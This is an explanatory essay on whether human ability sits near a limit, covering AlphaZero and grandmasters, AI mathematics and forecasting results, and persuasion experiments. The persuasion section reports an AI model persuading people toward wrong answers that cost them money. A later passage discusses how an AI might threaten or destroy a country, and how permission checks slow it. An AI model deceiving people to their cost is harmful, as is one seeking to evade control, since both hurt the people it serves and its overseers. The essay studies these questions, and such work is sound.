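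Those decades without progress did not show a limit on human ability. Professionals had studied one another's games and followed the same principles, so they made the same mistakes, and nobody was strong enough to point them out. Skilled people in other fields who feel that nobody could be much better than they are may be making the same error. They could be right, as Tinsley would have been, but the feeling isn't much evidence without a stronger player or a proof.

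### Can grandmasters learn what AlphaZero knows?

If people can understand how a superhuman machine plays, they may be able to catch up with it or at least supervise it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* using AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself.

The researchers looked for directions in the network's internal activity that distinguish between the lines of play it chooses and those it rejects. Each direction is a candidate concept, such as a reason to gain space before recapturing a pawn. They kept a candidate only if it contained something missing from human games and another AI program could learn it from examples.

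Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then each solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
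| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Each attempted 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, and their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the new puzzles may have been easier, and the study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves.

The players' comments suggest they learned something. In one puzzle, AlphaZero prepared to push a pawn from in front of its own king, which players are usually taught not to do because it exposes the king. The grandmaster working on it missed the plan and called part of it "not natural" when he saw it, but he understood why it worked. He found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles on that concept and two in the last four.

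Other lessons failed. One grandmaster correctly chose to advance a pawn in a practice puzzle but rejected a similar idea in the final test because he thought the opponent could keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero's evaluation gave more weight to the space gained. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more familiar one.

So people can grasp at least some of what a much stronger player knows. This fits Davidmanheim's observation that people can mostly follow AlphaZero's games. But the researchers chose concepts that were easy to teach, and they tested four of the best players in the world. Understanding a plan afterwards is also much easier than finding it during a game. Although leading players have studied with strong programs for many years, Stockfish is still far ahead of them.

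### Better judgement or more search?

Chollet could answer that chess programs win by calculating more, which would be an advantage in speed rather than quality. The newsletter Second Thoughts similarly suggests that the strategic patterns in chess suit the human brain fairly well, but that even a player with very good judgement gains from exploring thousands of lines of play, which people can't do.

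AlphaGo Zero's developers tested its neural network with and without search. Without search, the network evaluated each position once and played the move it scored highest. It had a rating of about 3,055 on their scale, compared with 5,185 when it could search ahead. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, and an earlier version that beat the European champion 5–0 was rated 3,144. The network's judgement alone was therefore enough to play at roughly the level of a professional, and adding search took it far beyond the best human players.

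Later work in chess suggests a larger role for judgement. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network on ten million games in which the chess engine Stockfish had evaluated the moves. Without searching ahead, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Lichess ratings run higher than official ones, but this is still grandmaster level.

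Better evaluation of positions also improved Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible moves. In 2020 its developers replaced much of the hand-written evaluation with a small neural network. The network takes longer to run, so the program examines fewer positions a second. Even so, between versions 11 and 12 its rating rose by 168 points in short games and 105 in long ones, according to Computer Chess Index.

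So machines play these games better as well as faster, but it is hard to say how much of an advantage they have in quality. A network does millions of multiplications to judge a position once, and nobody knows how to compare these with the steps a grandmaster's brain takes when glancing at the board.

AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to learn chess, while a person who played 20 games a day for 50 years would play 365,000. Machines' stronger play therefore doesn't show that people learn games inefficiently.

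### From five percent to almost everything

Mathematics tests general reasoning better than games do, since a solver can't rely on having practised the same game millions of times. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. Each has an answer that a computer can check, such as a large number. The hardest group, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that could take a specialist weeks.

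When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI system solved about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can't explain the rise. Even if every correct answer had been marked wrong on 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems, a perfect solver would still have scored 58 percent.

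No individual could match Astra's score in a reasonable time, because the problems come from too many branches of mathematics. In 2025 Epoch gave eight teams of mathematicians and students four and a half hours on 23 problems, mostly from the easier tiers. The average team solved about 19 percent, and the teams together solved about 35 percent. People had already solved every Tier 4 problem, or Epoch couldn't have checked the answers. Astra's score therefore shows that one machine can do what many specialists can do between them, but we need to look at unsolved problems to see whether it can do more.

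### Which new theorems are real?

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website, marking which are still open. They have become a popular test for AI, and an early claim showed why such results need checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about, which is useful but isn't new mathematics.

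In a more careful survey, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Tony Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 problems that the site listed as open, and experts examined 200 of the most promising answers. More than two-thirds were fundamentally wrong. Many of the others were correct only under a reading that made the problem trivial. Thirteen answered the question Erdős had meant to ask, but eight of these solutions were already in the literature, leaving five that seemed to be new. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them, not because they were especially hard.

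The claims have since become far bigger. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). One is about where the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, can't equal zero. Another claims to prove part of the Hodge conjecture, also a Clay prize problem.

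Many of the manuscripts include a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A proof that passes this check is almost certainly valid, even if no person has read it. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean matches the one in the manuscript, because a small change in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one. OpenAI says that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so those results are unconfirmed for now. The Clay Institute normally waits two years after publication to see whether mathematicians accept a solution before it awards a prize.

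If most of these results hold up, the machine has gone further than any person has on hundreds of questions. We would still need to know how many problems it attempted. Feng and colleagues got five apparently new solutions from 700 problems, and a system with that success rate could produce a long list of theorems by trying enough questions.

Automatic checking makes this kind of search very effective, because a system can make thousands of bad attempts and keep the one that works. Mathematicians have used computers in a similar way for decades. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases. The theorem is true even though the computer's checking involved no insight.

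OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort was also an enormous search. Its agents ran for a total of as many hours as one person would work full-time in nearly 500 years. But if Noam Brown is right that using many agents contributed little, most of the improvement came from a model that reasons better or for longer.

Mathematicians can study the model's proofs to help settle whether it used insight or search. If they find new ideas they can use on other problems, as Go players did with AlphaGo's moves, that would be good evidence of insight. A proof made up of thousands of unrelated cases would suggest search. Testing the model on a fresh set of open problems with a small budget, and counting every failure, would also help.

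## Are people near the limit in forecasting and persuasion?

Chess and mathematics may be unusual in how far machines can surpass the best people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet rather than a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They think few real tasks resemble chess, in which human limitations let a machine "blow past" people. Many other tasks, they write, involve a lot of irreducible error because chance partly decides the outcome, and "human performance is essentially near that limit" (quoted by Smith in Asia Times).

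Narayanan and Kapoor turned this claim about performance into two predictions. The first is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at predicting elections and other geopolitical events. They are most confident of this when the people work in teams and have "simple automated tools" to help them. A reader's comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, quotes them making the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest.

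A machine that beats only amateurs, or beats experts by a tiny margin, wouldn't refute either prediction, though the predictions don't specify how big a lead would be meaningful. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, describes both predictions as already falsified or soon to be.

### How good can a forecast be?

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes/no question, it is

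(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose a candidate's true chance of winning an election is 70 percent. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and can expect a score of

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

No other forecast has a better expected score, so the whole 0.21 is irreducible error. More generally, if the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

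p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²,

and only the second part comes from the forecaster's mistakes. Someone who says 60 percent expects a score of 0.22, which is just 0.01 worse than perfect.

Such a small difference is hard to detect, so a perfect forecaster can look no better than an imperfect one for a long time. If every question were like this one, the perfect forecaster would have to answer about 340 of them before her expected lead over someone who always says 60 percent reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

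The irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster knows. If 70 percent is the best estimate from the polls, someone who has also seen reliable early counts may estimate 95 percent and expect a score of about 0.05. A machine that finds more relevant information can therefore do better than the limit for people who haven't seen it.

Chaos makes better information less useful than it sounds. Suppose that in some system a small error in measuring the present doubles every two days. If we measure the present 1,000 times more finely, the error needs about ten doublings to grow back to its old size, because 2^10 is 1,024. The gain is

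2 days × log₂(1,000) ≈ 20 days.

If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, a measurement a million times finer would extend the forecast by only about 40 days. But people may be some way from such a limit. Weather is chaotic, yet meteorologists have extended their useful forecasts by about a day per decade. For election campaigns, it isn't clear that forecast errors double at a fixed rate.

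Most people are clearly not at the limit in forecasting. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. It is less clear whether superforecasters could still improve.

### Have machines caught up with the best forecasters?

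Several papers have claimed that AI beats superforecasters, but they tested it on events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions these results because information about the outcome can leak into such tests. Tests that use events that haven't happened yet are more convincing.

ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes some of its questions from data series, such as share prices. Others come from prediction markets and similar websites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. An earlier analysis by the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, found that the superforecasters were ahead of the best models by 0.017 Brier points. If the superforecasters had always given the true chance, that gap would mean the models typically missed it by about 13 percentage points.

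By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The best of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no system had done before.

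However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. People and the latest models have answered entirely different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the questions' difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving models are being compared with a human score that hasn't been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

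Another weakness of the market questions is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested did worse than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number tested. The source is a pseudonymous forum post, though it includes its code. If the calculation is right, either the prices are already close to the limit or there are too few questions to show who can improve on them.

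ForecastBench compares AI with a trained group, as the prediction requires, but it shows at most a tie, and the two did not answer the same set of questions.

The first outright win by an AI came on 5 September 2026, in a seasonal cup run by Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts of all kinds of events. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. But they beat individuals, not a team, and anyone who comes first among hundreds has probably been lucky as well as skilful. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had earlier compared such results to exhibition matches.

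### Ten professionals against ten bots

The closest match to the prediction is FutureEval, a series of tournaments that Metaculus runs. In early 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and AI systems ("bots") answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus says it hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten bots that had done best on other questions and combined their forecasts into one, then did the same with the ten Pros' forecasts.

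On a yes/no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. For example, the bots score −20 if they gave the actual outcome a 50 percent chance and the Pros gave it about 61 percent.

In four rounds between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the bots' average scores against the Pros were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives their score for early 2026 as −1.25, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives −0.26 for the summer. The bots would score −0.26 if they gave the actual outcome a 50 percent chance and the Pros gave it 50.1 percent.

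Neither 2026 result is statistically significant. The spring result is compatible with anything from a Pro lead of nearly five points to a bot lead of more than two. When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February, it projected that AI could pass the Pros by mid-2027.

This test uses a team of trained people and gives both sides the same questions. But the questions range from politics and elections to how many cars Tesla would deliver, so it doesn't measure geopolitical forecasting alone. The Pros may also have had more help than the "simple automated tool" Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, such as a language model. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis.

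Their forecasting prediction has therefore narrowly held so far. No test described here shows an AI meaningfully outperforming a trained team at geopolitical forecasting.

### Does a draw mean that both have reached the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect people and machines to perform equally well if both had reached the same irreducible error. But the two would also be level for a while if an improving machine were overtaking people who were far from the limit. Chess programs and champions were about level in the late 1990s, and the programs kept improving.

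We could begin to tell these explanations apart by averaging the two teams' forecasts. Suppose an event's true chance is 70 percent, and the Pros forecast 60 percent and the bots 80 percent. Each team's expected Brier score is 0.22, but the average forecast, 70 percent, has a better expected score of 0.21. Nobody knows the true chance of a real event, but if the average beat both teams over many questions, both must have been making avoidable errors.

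Results from the spring tournament suggest that single bots still make errors that others can correct. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, though the differences are small and noisy. Adding more bots helps only up to a point, because the later ones are worse forecasters. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Reading more is also an obvious way for the machines to improve. De Neufville says AI can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. One company's agent read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer a single question. He thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that judgement matters less than he used to believe because people often rely on it only when a full analysis would take too long. He doesn't think the agents are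 near their limit, because they also have flaws that should be fairly easy to fix, such as being unable to open some web pages.

Some developers have made money from their systems' forecasts. One reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If market prices were as accurate as possible, a profit like that would have to come from luck or from getting the news first. But developers who lost money had less reason to report it, so this is weak evidence that market prices could be more accurate.

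Machines may be weaker at questions that matter more to governments, such as how a policy would change the crime rate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these "if this, then what?" questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters, though the experts had no up-to-date measurement.

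Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists predictions by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems side by side. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, so once enough outcomes are known, scores for these forecasts would allow a more political comparison, closer to the prediction's subject.

### Debate champions against AI

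AI is already clearly more persuasive than trained people, at least in typed conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people and AI systems tried to persuade a total of 6,923 participants.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. They measured the effect against a control group that had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

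The human persuaders included random members of the public, the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The canvassers had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

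| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points on average. (The last row compares the debaters only with the AI systems in the second experiment, which averaged slightly more.) The researchers also estimated the ability of each of the 275 people in the first two experiments. The best raised agreement by an estimated 9.9 points, four points less than the AI.

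Forty-three of the debaters were coached for eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Their results improved by one point, which could be chance. Like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, they had full access to a stronger player but remained well behind it.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Still, the debaters fell well short of the best possible performance in these conversations, which is evidence against people being near the limit in persuasion.

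### Is giving to charity against the giver's interest?

The prediction was about persuading people to *act* against their own interest, and agreeing with a policy proposal requires no sacrifice. The fourth experiment came closer to testing the prediction. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

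Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Donors end up with less money, but someone who cares about children may consider 21 pence well spent. The researchers had told the AI to explain what donations achieve, and if its facts were right, it may have helped people do something they already valued. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction applies more naturally to someone who sends their savings to a swindler or gives a stranger their password, which is also the kind of persuasion that worries safety researchers most.

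Researchers can ethically test something like a swindle only on a small scale. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to succeed, including when it argued for wrong answers, and the quiz takers it misled earned less. Like the victims of most swindles, they acted against their own interest only because they had been deceived.

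However, the human persuaders in Schoenegger and colleagues' test of a harmful choice were ordinary online workers, not trained persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues did test trained persuaders, but on a choice that may not have been against anyone's interest. Neither experiment strictly refutes the prediction, but an experiment that tested trained persuaders on a harmful choice could test it fairly.

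### Better arguments, or more of them?

The AI was much faster than the debaters. It replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while they took about 95 seconds to write 54. At that rate, a debater would need more than eight minutes to write a reply as long as the AI's.

To test how much this mattered, the researchers made some AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before replying and keep their messages to about the length of a debater's. These AIs' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

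The restriction made the AI both slower and briefer, so this comparison can't show which change mattered. Other evidence suggests it was the amount of information. The AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation when restricted, down from about 37. The restriction also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how well it understood them.

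Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims also predicted persuasion very well. The truth of the claims made little difference, and participants were largely unable to tell which were true. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the AI won mainly by making more claims in the time available, not by reasoning better.

On this evidence, the AI's lead fits Chollet's view better than Narayanan and Kapoor's. At human speed and length, it was only about as persuasive per conversation as some of the world's best debaters, even though its conversations had more exchanges (about 6.4, compared with 4.7), so it showed no sign of a quality advantage over them. But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about performance, and a speed advantage counts towards performance.

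Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest reply would be that the experiment took away people's tools. To keep out AI-written text, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, and they also prevented the human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. They acknowledge that such rules may have slowed people down. With a file of prepared arguments, a debater could send 300 words almost at once, and a team could find the right passage faster than one person. Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions mention both teams and simple tools, so repeating the experiment with both would be a fairer test of what trained people can do.

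## Does a small lead in ability bring a small lead in results?

Suppose premise 2 is true, and a perfect reasoner would be only slightly better than the smartest people. Chollet's conclusion that the capability gap will stay modest also requires that a slightly better reasoner get only slightly better results. This is usually true in an exam, where a student who knows 98 percent of the answers scores one point more than a student who knows 97 percent. But it often isn't true in sport, where a swimmer who is 1 percent faster than everyone else will win nearly every race and most of the prize money.

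### Is the brain the bottleneck?

Chollet had already argued in his 2017 essay that greater intelligence would bring limited results, though he didn't claim then that people are near a limit. His reason was that a mind can achieve only what its surroundings allow, and that "our environment, not our brain" now holds us back. He argued that a gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, that people with extraordinary IQs don't take over the world today, and that physics advanced no faster between 1950 and 2000 than in the half-century before.

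Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped to found. He argued that Einstein's career can't tell us what a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster would achieve, because Einstein's brain was neither. Chimpanzees and humans both depend on their environment, he noted, but humans have better brains and have walked on the Moon. He added that a limit doesn't have to be low, just as a supernova isn't infinitely hot but is still far too hot for anyone to survive in a fireproof suit.

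The comparison with chimpanzees shows that better brains can bring enormous results. But people had those brains long before they had cities, which supports Chollet's point about surroundings. The gap in ability between chimpanzees and people is also much larger than the gap premise 2 allows between people and machines.

Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much faster thinking would speed up research. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster but who couldn't do new experiments in physics or biology. He suggested that their field might progress 50 times as fast. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows what this guess implies. If thinking takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, then

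overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s].

If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster (s = 1,000), research speeds up 50-fold only if thinking originally took about 98 percent of the time (p). If researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for results, even infinitely fast thought would at most double their speed.

The record of progress doesn't settle the argument, because the rate of progress depends on what we count. Chollet called scientific progress linear, and Yudkowsky replied that world GDP has grown exponentially. In The Korea Times, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributes far less to a doubling than before but adds far more transistors,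 because doubling a chip with 2,300 transistors, the number in Intel's first microprocessor, adds 2,300, while doubling one with 20 billion adds 20 billion.

### Problems that are too easy or too hard

Extra intelligence may also bring only small gains because of the problems it is applied to, as the political writer Richard Hanania argued in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (2023). Some problems are so easy that extra ability is useless. Once you understand why 5 × 5 = 25, a higher IQ won't help you understand it better. Other problems, such as predicting world GDP in 2250, are so hard that extra ability barely helps.

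Hanania suspects that most problems belong to one group or the other. He thinks we overrate intelligence because we focus so much on the narrow band of problems that some people can solve and others can't. He called himself a complete novice on AI and said his confidence was low.

He may be right about how many problems fall in that band, but we also need to know how much they matter. Suppose doctors can solve 600 of 1,000 medical problems, a slightly better mind could solve 610, and nobody could ever solve the other 390. The better mind would solve less than 2 percent more problems, but one of the extra ten may be Alzheimer's disease.

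Hanania also doubted that a machine could learn to take over the world through simulation, the way programs learned to play chess. A simulated game of chess is the same as a real one, but nobody has an exact copy of the world to practise on. His readers objected that a driver can cross America without predicting what every other car will do, and that killing people is easier than controlling them. Hanania accepted that his argument from complexity now seemed wrong. The difficulty of predicting society is therefore less reassuring if a machine only has to destroy a country, not run it.

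### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Other readers brought up speed. One wrote that he is already intelligent enough never to lose at noughts and crosses, but that he would lose to a machine that thinks a million times faster if he had to play a million games in a week.

Hanania said he didn't know how to think about speed. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose argument he considered a better version of his own. Pinker made it in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published the debate as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022).

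Aaronson imagined a simulation of Einstein's brain that ran 1,000 times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Pinker objected that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching faster hardly helps. If each extra bit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates, a search 1,000 times faster can cover theories only about ten bits longer, because 2^10 is 1,024. Pinker added that science has to wait for particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, however fast scientists think.

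Aaronson replied to the first objection that a simulated Einstein would have Einstein's talent for knowing where to look, rather than searching blindly, and that the extra speed would multiply that talent. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the second objection, because the simulation would still have to wait for people to do its experiments, as Aaronson had already accepted.

The history of general relativity supports both men. Astronomers couldn't confirm its prediction about the bending of starlight until an eclipse in 1919, more than three years after Einstein had finished the theory. But the theory also explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that the astronomer Le Verrier had reported in 1859. Astronomers had the data for 56 years before anyone could explain them.

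Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also expects the outside world to slow AI down, even though he writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that most people underestimate how radical the benefits of AI could be. He treats intelligence as one factor of production among several, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on his ideas, lists five constraints: slow experiments, missing data, the complexity of some systems, people who resist or must stay involved, and the laws of physics.

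Mukunda questions Amodei's forecast that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He cites Amodei's own example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. But the example is consistent with the forecast, because even diminishing returns can add up to a tenfold speed-up.

### A formula for choosing what to test

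Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turned this kind of argument into a model. A researcher faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a share r are productive, and tests one at a time. Ability is a number b between 0 and 1. With probability b, the researcher picks the best hypothesis in the pool. Otherwise she picks one at random, which is productive with probability r. Her chance of a productive choice is therefore

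b + (1 − b) × r.

A researcher with ability b1 makes discoveries faster than one with ability b2 by a factor of

[b1 + (1 − b1) × r] ÷ [b2 + (1 − b2) × r].

Luuk sets b at 0.9 for a superintelligent researcher and 0.1 for a regular one, which gives these results:

| Productive share of hypotheses | Regular researcher's chance | Superintelligent researcher's chance | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 95% | 1.7 |
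| 10% | 19% | 91% | 4.8 |
| 1% | 10.9% | 90.1% | 8.3 |
| Almost none | 10% | 90% | 9 |

If half the hypotheses are productive, even someone who chooses badly will soon find one. If hardly any are, random choices almost never succeed, and the speed-up approaches 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. It can't go any higher, however hard the problem is. In Luuk's simulations of six research settings, the speed-ups ranged from 1.8 to 8.9.

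The ceiling of nine is b1 ÷ b2, and Luuk chose both numbers, so it doesn't limit real machines to nine times human ability at research. He also ran the simulations with less able researchers, at 0.009 and 0.0009, which raises the ceiling to 100 and 1,000. If people are at 0.9, a perfect researcher could be at most 11 percent faster. So in this model a small lead in ability does bring a small lead in results, as Chollet's conclusion requires. But we can't learn from the model whether the lead is small, because the human value is an input, and Luuk set his regular researcher at 0.1, far from the limit.

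In the model, every test also takes the same time, whoever chose it. Suppose 10 percent of hypotheses are productive, each test takes a month and a project needs 100 discoveries. The regular researcher would take about 44 years and the superintelligent one about nine. If each test took a second, they would take about nine minutes and two minutes. The ratio is the same, but other people would have years to respond in the first case and only minutes in the second.

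Better researchers can gain in ways that this fixed cost leaves out. They might invent a cheaper test, or settle a question with existing data, as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit. They might also think of a hypothesis that nobody else had proposed.

Luuk found that requiring permission for certain steps reduces the advantage of superintelligence. In one digital setting, it cut the speed-up from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Suppose one researcher needs 90 days for a project and another needs ten, so the second is nine times as fast. If both must also wait 20 days for approval, they take 110 and 30 days, and the second is less than four times as fast.

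### When one mistake ruins the whole job

A small lead matters much more when every step of a job has to be right. Someone who gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

A small lead in ability can bring a large lead in results when a job has many steps and a mistake on any of them ruins it. If one worker gets each step right 99 percent of the time, another 99.9 percent, and their mistakes are independent, then on a job with 100 steps the first succeeds about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100) and the second about 90 percent (0.999^100). With 500 steps, the rates are 0.7 percent and 61 percent, a roughly 90-fold difference, though both workers are within one percentage point of perfection on each step.

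The economist Michael Kremer used this idea in 1993 to explain large differences in wages. He named his theory after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If one worker's mistake can ruin a valuable product, it makes sense to pay much more for workers who are only slightly more reliable.

Checking can remove most of this advantage. If the first worker finds and corrects nine out of ten of her mistakes before they do harm, she is as reliable as the second. The advantage is greatest when mistakes stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. In 1999, for example, NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

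The same arithmetic makes defence difficult. A guard who stops 99 percent of attacks has only a 37 percent chance of stopping 100 in a row, and the attackers need to succeed only once. Hanania noted that only one of the possible ways of threatening humanity would have to work.

Pinker, however, saw a similar weakness in arguments that AI threatens our existence. In an email exchange with Hanania, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that they rely on one dubious assumption after another. If an argument needs ten independent assumptions and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all are true is only about 11 percent.

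### How a small edge wins a contest

In his essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that proofs that a problem is hard usually concern perfect solutions to the worst cases, which people seldom need. He is responding to an argument much like Pinker's point about exponential searches. It holds that many problems become so much harder as they grow that even a far more powerful machine might hardly do better than people. Finding the shortest route through many places is a famously hard problem of this kind, but computers have found a route through 1.9 million places on Earth that is at most 0.05 percent longer than the best possible one.

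Gwern also argues that small advantages on individual tasks can have large consequences, because they can compound. A standard result in probability theory, known as the gambler's ruin, shows how this works in a contest. Suppose two companies start with N units of money each, and in every round one company takes a unit from the other, until one of them is bankrupt. If the better company wins each round with probability p, its chance of surviving is

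1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^N].

With p = 0.55, the better company's chance of winning is 55 percent if each company starts with one unit, 88 percent if each starts with ten, and more than 99.99 percent if each starts with 50. The better company has an 87 percent chance even if it starts with ten units and its rival starts with 90.

But the better company needs many small rounds to benefit from its edge. If its rival can raise the stakes to ten units a round, the better company could be bankrupt after the first round, and its chance of winning overall falls from 87 percent to 21 percent. An edge also helps little if the weaker side can always force a draw, as in noughts and crosses.

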